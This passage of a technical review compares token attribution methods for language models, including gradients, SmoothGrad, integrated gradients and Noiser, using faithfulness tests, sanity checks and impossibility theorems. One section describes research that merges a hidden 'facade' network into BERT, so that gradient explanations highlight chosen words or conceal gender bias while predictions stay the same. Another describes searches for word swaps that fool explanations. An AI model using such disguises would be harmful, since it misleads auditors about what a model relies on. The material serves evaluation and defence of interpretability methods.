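DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference input instead of derivatives. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method. Random scores look better here than every established gradient method, but they kept about four times as many words.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that the average equals a fixed share $\pi$:

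$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from low to high and report the area under the resulting curve. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and another gives (0.81, 0.25, 0.09, 0.01). The rankings are identical, but the first would keep 1.8 tokens on average and the second 1.16. For $\pi=0.45$, the first needs $\alpha=1$ and the second $\alpha=0.5$, which turns its scores into exactly those of the first.

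The correction does not remove every effect of scale. Halving the first method's scores gives (0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05). Raising these to a power of about 0.49 brings their average to 0.45 and gives (0.67, 0.50, 0.39, 0.23), which is much flatter than the original. Gradient scores have no natural upper limit and some are negative, so the outcome still depends on how the user maps them to the range from 0 to 1.

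### Gradient methods against random scores

Grad-ELLM looks at the attention blocks at the position that predicts the next token. Such a block outputs a weighted sum $\mathbf{o}=\sum_i\lambda_i\mathbf{v}_i$, where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the content taken from position $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its weight. With $\mathbf{w}$ as the gradient of the predicted token's logit with respect to $\mathbf{o}$, the score is

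$$H_i=\max(0,\;\lambda_i\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$$

added up over several layers. This is gradient times input applied inside the model with the attention weights held constant, except that Huang and Chan replace those weights with match scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The replacement gives some credit to tokens that attention nearly ignored and makes the heat maps dense. Like other scores taken inside a model, $H_i$ describes a position, not strictly the token there.

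The first version of their paper, from January 2026, gave these corrected results, averaged over three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. Higher is better:

| Method | Llama: sufficiency | Llama: comprehensiveness | Mistral: sufficiency | Mistral: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
| Gradient times input | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.334 | 0.401 |
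| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.339 | 0.906 | 0.335 | 0.399 |
| Random scores | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |

Random scores beat all four established gradient methods in three of the four columns and roughly tied with them in the other. Huang and Chan suggested that Mistral relies on many words at once, so scattered damage affects its output more. That can't be the whole explanation, because random scores also did better on Llama. Soft-NC counts any change in the model's output, even if the output becomes nonsense, and zeroing words at random may break more phrases than removing a few neighbouring ones.

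The Llama averages for comprehensiveness also depend heavily on one dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Random scores reached a Soft-NC of 2.381 on BoolQ. Soft-NC exceeds 1 when partial masking changes the output more than zeroing everything does.

For the revised version, Huang and Chan averaged over 15 random masks instead of 3, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On Mistral, the plain gradient still fell below random scores on comprehensiveness (0.490 against 0.499), as did gradient times input (0.493). The gaps are too small to show that these methods are worse than chance, but a method that identifies what a model relies on should do much better than chance. Most methods beat random scores only when the masks kept more than half of the words, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use a heat map to find a few decisive tokens.

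The revision added a test that freezes the attention weights at their values for the original text, so that masking a token removes its content without redirecting attention. It also added the ordinary test, with attention free to change, on Llama-3.1-70B:

| Method | Llama 8B, frozen: suff. | Llama 8B, frozen: comp. | Mistral 7B, frozen: suff. | Mistral 7B, frozen: comp. | Llama 70B: suff. | Llama 70B: comp. |
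|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.575 | 0.516 | 0.553 | 0.644 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient times input | 0.582 | 0.523 | 0.551 | 0.611 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.571 | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.584 | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.609 | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random scores | 0.482 | 0.466 | 0.476 | 0.602 | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.664 | 0.593 | 0.420 |

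With frozen attention, the gradient methods beat random scores almost everywhere. This suggests that they identify which tokens' content the model used but do not predict well what happens when attention shifts to other tokens, a plausible weakness of methods based on derivatives. On the 70B model, they clearly beat random scores at finding sufficient tokens, but three of the four fell below random on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan write that random scores perform poorly on their measures. In this table, random scores are consistently poor on sufficiency, but they are clearly poor on comprehensiveness only for the 8B model with frozen attention.

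Grad-ELLM has the best comprehensiveness on the 70B model. On the 8B model, it takes 0.32 seconds per film review, compared with 0.63 for the plain gradient and 6.45 for integrated gradients with 16 steps. But for each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers to add up that did best on the same measures they reported. They mostly ran the established gradient methods with library defaults, so some of Grad-ELLM's lead may come from this tuning.

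The gradient methods do somewhat better under conventional deletion. Huang and Chan removed tokens in steps of 5% and measured how readily the predicted label flipped. On Llama-3.1-8B the average was 0.246 for the plain gradient, 0.265 for gradient times input, 0.245 for integrated gradients and 0.231 for random scores. The plain gradient and integrated gradients beat random scores only on BoolQ, and flipped fewer predictions than random removal on both sets of film reviews. When Huang and Chan instead started with no tokens and added them back in order of score, all the gradient methods beat random scores on all three datasets.

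### Noise as a rival to gradients

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used the uncorrected soft measures to test Noiser, their gradient-free method. For each token, Noiser searches for the largest amount of random noise that can be added to the embedding without changing the prediction. It then takes the smallest of these amounts, adds that much noise to each token in turn, and records how far the probability of the original prediction falls. Keeping the noise small is meant to avoid the unnatural inputs that deletion creates.

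They added Soft-NS and Soft-NC together and reported the logarithm of each method's total divided by the total for random scores, so zero means no better than random. These are the averages over six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters:

| Method | Facts | Long-range agreement | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
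| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.48 | 1.95 | 1.52 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.52 | 2.58 | 1.89 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Occlusion hides tokens and measures the change in the output. In the long-range task, the model must predict a word that depends on an earlier one, such as "Tokyo" after "Japan", with a distracting sentence in between. The task's averages are doubtful because the results for the two Gemma models are identical to four decimal places for eight of the ten methods, which looks like a copying error.

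The gradient methods do much better against random scores here than in Huang and Chan's experiments. The two studies use different tasks and treat the number of words kept differently, so neither set of results refutes the other. Noiser's large lead would be more convincing if it remained after correcting for the number of words kept, since a method that spreads its scores widely gains from keeping more words.

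Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also gave the highest-scoring half of each prompt's words to a separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, and asked it to complete the sentence. The model recovered the answer for 51% of the facts with words chosen by occlusion, 45% with Noiser, 31% with gradient times input and 20% with integrated gradients. The researchers reasonably call this a measure of plausibility, since the model completing the sentences is not the one being explained.

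### Using the chosen tokens to steer a model

Of these studies, only *GrAInS* includes SmoothGrad, and it judges attribution methods by whether the tokens they pick are useful for changing a model's behaviour. Huang and Chan, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, Shilpika and colleagues, and *Counterfactuals* all leave SmoothGrad out.

The target is the log-probability of a preferred response, such as a true answer, minus that of a dispreferred one, such as a common misconception. For each of 50 examples, the procedure uses the attribution method to pick the three tokens that raise this difference most and the three that lower it most. It replaces each group with a baseline and records how the vector at the last token changes in every layer. The main direction of these changes across the examples becomes a steering vector, which is added to the model's internal vectors whenever the model generates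 text. If the attribution method picks the wrong tokens, the steering vector should work less well.

These are the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and keeping to the information in a given text (FaithEval):

| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
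| Random choice | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

Even random tokens raised the average by 2.7 points, so part of every gain comes from the steering procedure. The unsteered Toxigen score is 51.19 in the paper's main results. Using that score as the baseline would make all the gains on that test about three points smaller but would not affect the comparison between attribution methods.

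SmoothGrad outperformed the plain gradient on all three tests, by 2.8 points on average. This is the most direct evidence that smoothing helps on a recent language model, but it comes from one model and an indirect measure. Integrated gradients' 1.6-point lead over SmoothGrad is less informative because integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the embedding and the baseline, while SmoothGrad here uses the averaged gradient alone. In the older tests on agreement and sentiment, SmoothGrad did well only when multiplied by the input, a version *GrAInS* does not test.

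## Testing whether scores follow the model and stay stable

Researchers can also test attribution methods without annotating or deleting words. They can change the model, the text or the method, and check whether the scores change only when they should. These tests can expose a bad method, but passing them is weaker evidence that a method is good, because meaningless scores can pass some of them.

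### Randomizing the model's weights

If attribution scores reflect what a model has learned, destroying what it learned should change them. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing an image classifier's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and comparing each new heat map with the original.

The plain gradient passed because its maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

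With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the map of a bird still showed its outline after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the ranking by signed score stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survived because of the multiplication by the input. A black pixel has a value of zero, so gradient times input gives it a score of zero whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background therefore shows up in the map of any network.

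Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps for these networks differed substantially from those for normally trained networks, as they should.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized the weights of a BERT model trained on film reviews and tested integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the difference between input and baseline. Both versions passed, since the median similarity between the scores before and after randomization was close to zero. Multiplication does less harm with text than with images because embeddings have no visible outline to preserve, and because positive and negative products can cancel when the method sums them for each token.

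The version without multiplication may have passed only because its scores were rounding error. For the sentence "it is such a fantastic movie", the reported size of the scores was 4.3 with the multiplication and 0.00000024 without it. The second figure looks like the rounding error left when software adds up the signed entries of a gradient in BERT. Rounding error changes whenever the weights do, so it would pass this test, as would random scores.

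The text experiments covered only integrated gradients. The norm of the plain gradient might be less sensitive to randomization in BERT, because layer normalization tends to give larger gradients to tokens whose embeddings have smaller norms, regardless of what the later layers have learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result also depends on the task. When a picture shows a single object, a map that outlines the object can look right for any network. The study therefore used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, with one network trained to recognize the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network had learned to recognize, so it passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient.

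### Swapping words without changing the prediction

Two texts with the same meaning and the same prediction should usually get similar attribution scores. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that searches for exceptions. It sets each word's embedding to zero in turn to find the words that affect the scores most. Starting with those words, it tries replacing each one with up to 15 similar words of the same part of speech, rejects any replacement that changes the predicted label, and keeps the one that changes the scores most.

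The study tested the L1 norm of the gradient, integrated gradients and attention weights on six kinds of network and five datasets. The program's word replacements greatly reduced the correlation between the original scores and the new ones. In a news story about Romania offering to host an American air base, the program replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", "location" with "places" and "romania" with "rumania". The probability of the correct label, "World", fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the new integrated gradients scores had a correlation of −0.07 with the old ones.

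Even random word swaps changed the scores considerably. For integrated gradients on an LSTM that classified short film reviews, the reported results imply an average correlation between the original and new scores of about 0.35 when the program chose words and replacements at random, and close to zero when it searched for the swaps that changed the scores most. These averages cover texts with up to 40% of their words replaced.

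Clinton and Rumsfeld are different people, so these swaps do not always preserve the meaning. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, used a language model to suggest replacements that fit the sentence. They measured fragility as

$$\frac{(1-r)/2}{d}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the old and new scores and $d$ is the difference in meaning between the two texts, as estimated by another model. Given "press the delete key", the older program produced "newspaper the delete key", with a correlation of 0.6 and a fragility of 1.1. The new one produced "hit the delete key", with a correlation of −0.05 and a fragility of 30. For almost all combinations of model, method and dataset, the new program's overall estimate of fragility was 30% to 150% higher.

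Scores can change even when the attribution method is not at fault. If a review contains two words of praise and a swap replaces one with a weaker word, the model may rely more on the other and still predict the same label. Comparing leave-one-out scores before and after the swap would help show whether this happened.

Neither study tested SmoothGrad, so they don't show whether averaging over noise helps. For an embedding with 768 entries and noise 0.4 times as long as the embedding, SmoothGrad's stability bound is useful only for changes smaller than about 4% of the embedding's length. Replacing a word usually changes the embedding by much more.

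### Changing the model without changing its predictions

Models that make the same predictions on real text can have very different gradients, because gradients depend on how a model responds to nearby input embeddings that no text could produce.

Suppose each embedding is a single whole number and the model computes $f(x)=x$. Adding $g(x)=2\sin(2\pi x)$ to $f$ changes no output, because $g$ is zero at every whole number. But the derivative at every token rises from 1 to $1+4\pi\approx13.6$.

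Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did something similar to BERT classifiers. They trained a small second network, the "facade", to give every label about the same score while having large gradients at chosen words. They then added its outputs to those of the original classifier:

$$\tilde f(y\mid\mathbf{x})=f_{\text{orig}}(y\mid\mathbf{x})+g(y\mid\mathbf{x})$$

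Adding the same amount to every label's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the original classifier still determines the prediction. To disguise the facade, Wang and colleagues merged the two networks' weights layer by layer, so that the combined model runs on the standard code for the larger version of BERT. Reordering the rows and columns of the weight matrices makes the facade harder to spot.

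One facade directed the gradients to the first word of the text. These are the percentages of texts in which that word had the highest score:

| Method | Film reviews: original | Film reviews: merged | Sentence pairs: original | Sentence pairs: merged | Questions: original | Questions: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3 | 99.5 | 0.6 | 98.3 | 0.5 | 49.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9 | 98.3 | 1.1 | 97.1 | 0.4 | 62.7 |
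| Integrated gradients | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Accuracy on the film reviews was 92.7% before the merger and 92.8% after it, and the two models gave the same prediction for 99% of the reviews.

Wang and colleagues also showed that a facade could hide bias. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. In the original classifier, gradient times input gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" scores 15% above the average for all tokens. After they merged the classifier with a facade, the pronouns' scores were 56% below average. They reused a facade trained on film reviews, so a developer could add a ready-made facade to a different classifier.

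Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance of integrated gradients to implementation invariance: two models that give identical outputs for all inputs get identical scores. This can't be the full explanation, because plain gradients have the same property. A more likely reason is that the facade learned to have large gradients at real texts. SmoothGrad computes gradients close to those texts, while integrated gradients computes most of its gradients farther away. But integrated gradients is not immune. When Wang and colleagues first trained the original classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of film reviews.

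More noise might have protected SmoothGrad. In the example with whole numbers, the averaged derivative is still 11.3 with $\sigma=0.1$ but falls to 1.09 with $\sigma=0.5$. If the facade's output on noisy copies stays within $c$ of a constant, Stein's lemma shows that its averaged gradient is at most $0.80\,c/\sigma$ long. That limit can still be loose. With a 768-entry embedding and noise 0.4 times as long as the embedding, a facade whose output varies by only 0.01 could change a token's dot-product score by as much as 0.55.

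Anyone reading gradient scores from a model that someone else trained should therefore check them by removing or replacing words, which relies only on the model's outputs. LIME and SHAP also avoid gradients, but other researchers have found ways to manipulate them too. Wang and colleagues recommend using several very different methods, since it is unclear whether one model could mislead them all. Fine-tuning the model might remove a facade, but it also changes the model, so a change in the scores would not prove that a facade had been there.

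An honest developer has no reason to add a facade, but ordinary training rewards correct predictions and does not directly control the input gradients. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that these gradients are informative.

### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give conflicting results for the same prediction. Neely and colleagues (2022) found that attribution methods agreed poorly on how to rank the tokens of a text. In an extreme case, the plain gradient and SHAP rankings of the seven tokens in the review "Great movie for a great nap!" have a correlation of exactly zero.

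Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they can measure different things. For example, when either of two facts is enough for a prediction, leave-one-out credits neither and integrated gradients can credit both, and both results describe the model correctly.

Agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right, either. On the merged model for film reviews, gradient times input and SmoothGrad both nearly always ranked the first word as most important, but the facade had distorted the gradients that both methods use. Methods that use similar gradients tend to share their errors, so agreement between a gradient method and a deletion test is more informative than agreement between two gradient methods.

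### Preferences for certain positions and words

Some disagreements may arise because a method tends to favour certain positions or words. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such preferences using random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so that there was nothing to learn from the data. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third arranged different punctuation marks in random order.

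They trained ten copies each of BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same type, on 8,000 sequences from each dataset. For each method, they then recorded where the highest-scoring token fell in 1,000 new sequences. With no preference, all 20 positions would come first equally often. The table shows how far the results were from that even spread, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1:

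| Method | Words and full stops: BERT | ModernBERT | Full stops and commas: BERT | ModernBERT | Different marks: BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by input | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
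| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The plain gradient had the strongest preference in five of the six columns. On full stops and commas with ModernBERT, it strongly favoured the start of the sequence.

Kamp and colleagues measured preferences for particular tokens in the same way. Averaged over the six methods, the preferences were stronger on ModernBERT (0.15, 0.06 and 0.29 on the three datasets) than on BERT (0.05, 0.04 and 0.19). The largest value was 0.56, for the plain gradient on ModernBERT with different punctuation marks.

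These preferences may come partly from the models. A model that has learned nothing useful still computes some function of its input, and that function may be most sensitive to the first token. Differences between methods on the same model suggest that the methods contribute too, but those differences could also arise because the methods measure different things. A low figure doesn't mean that a method is accurate, since random scores would also show almost no preference.

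Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others had the strongest position preference in all six combinations of model and dataset. They cautiously suggest that an outlier is more likely to be unreliable. But when most methods have fairly weak position preferences, the method that differs most from them will usually have the strongest one.

For a more realistic test, they trained the models to recognize texts that describe causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, either all describing a cause and effect or none doing so, and the data included all six orders of each set. If one sentence in a set provides the strongest evidence, the top-scoring token should fall in the first, second and third sentences equally often across the six orders. With BERT, it fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially when the text described no causes. Position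 had less effect overall with ModernBERT. Both models classified the texts almost perfectly, so a skew towards later sentences could mean that the model relies more on them, that the attribution method gives them higher scores, or both.

Retraining a model can also change its scores legitimately, because equally good models can rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) starts from this fact and gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For instance, if "superb" and "brilliant" nearly always appeared in the same reviews, one classifier could rely on "superb" and another on "brilliant". A ranking that put "superb" first for both would be stable but wrong about the second classifier.

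### A limit on integrated gradients and SHAP

Users may not be able to answer their questions even with exact, unmanipulated scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both linear and complete, such as integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score that its own function would give it.

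Take a model with one input, which is 1, and a baseline of 0. Completeness alone then fixes the score at $f(1)-f(0)$:

| Model | Complete score | Derivative at 1 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| $2x-x^2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| $3x-2x^2$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| $x^2-x$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |

The first three models have the same score, but a small increase in the input raises the first model's output, barely changes the second's and lowers the third's. The fourth model's score is zero, although its output responds to the input. Adding more inputs doesn't help, because if a model adds any of these functions to a function of its other inputs, the first input still has the same score as in the table, by linearity.

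The theorem applies to any rule that uses the score to decide between two ways the model might behave near the input, such as rising or falling. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities that the rule is right in the worst case for models of the first and second kind. Then

$$p_0+p_1\le1$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. The result assumes that the baseline lies outside the region in question and that the possible models include functions that can bend freely outside that region, as neural networks can.

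Of the methods in this report, the theorem covers exact SHAP and exact integrated gradients, including versions with curved paths chosen independently of the model. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, gradient times input or SmoothGrad, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can show whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes, but it can still fail for larger ones.

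The theorem is about the worst case, so they also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images. The experiments did not include text.

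People reading token scores usually want to know what would happen if a word were absent, not if its embedding changed slightly. For a model with one token, a complete score answers that question provided that the baseline represents the word's absence. With several tokens, it may not, for example when either of two facts in the input is enough for the prediction.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it directly. If the output can't change faster than the input, then by their formula five random checks have at least a 92% chance of detecting whether a change of up to 0.05 in one input can move the output by 0.01. Checking ten inputs together takes about 20,000 runs. In text, to test whether a prediction depends on the word "hate", someone can replace it with several other words and rerun the model each time.

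Another option is to train an attribution method for the specific question. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of a model's internal components in *Matryoshka Attribution*. At each training step, their method randomly chooses how many components to keep, partly replaces the values of the lower-ranked ones with values from a different input, and adjusts the ranking to reduce a user-defined error. They point out that the theorem doesn't apply, because the method learns an order instead of scores with a fixed total, and because it optimizes the user's own measure. The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for locating important components, while the runner-up scored 1.95. Most of this work concerns components inside the model, and the ranking comes from training on many examples, so the method does not directly replace token scores for a single prompt.
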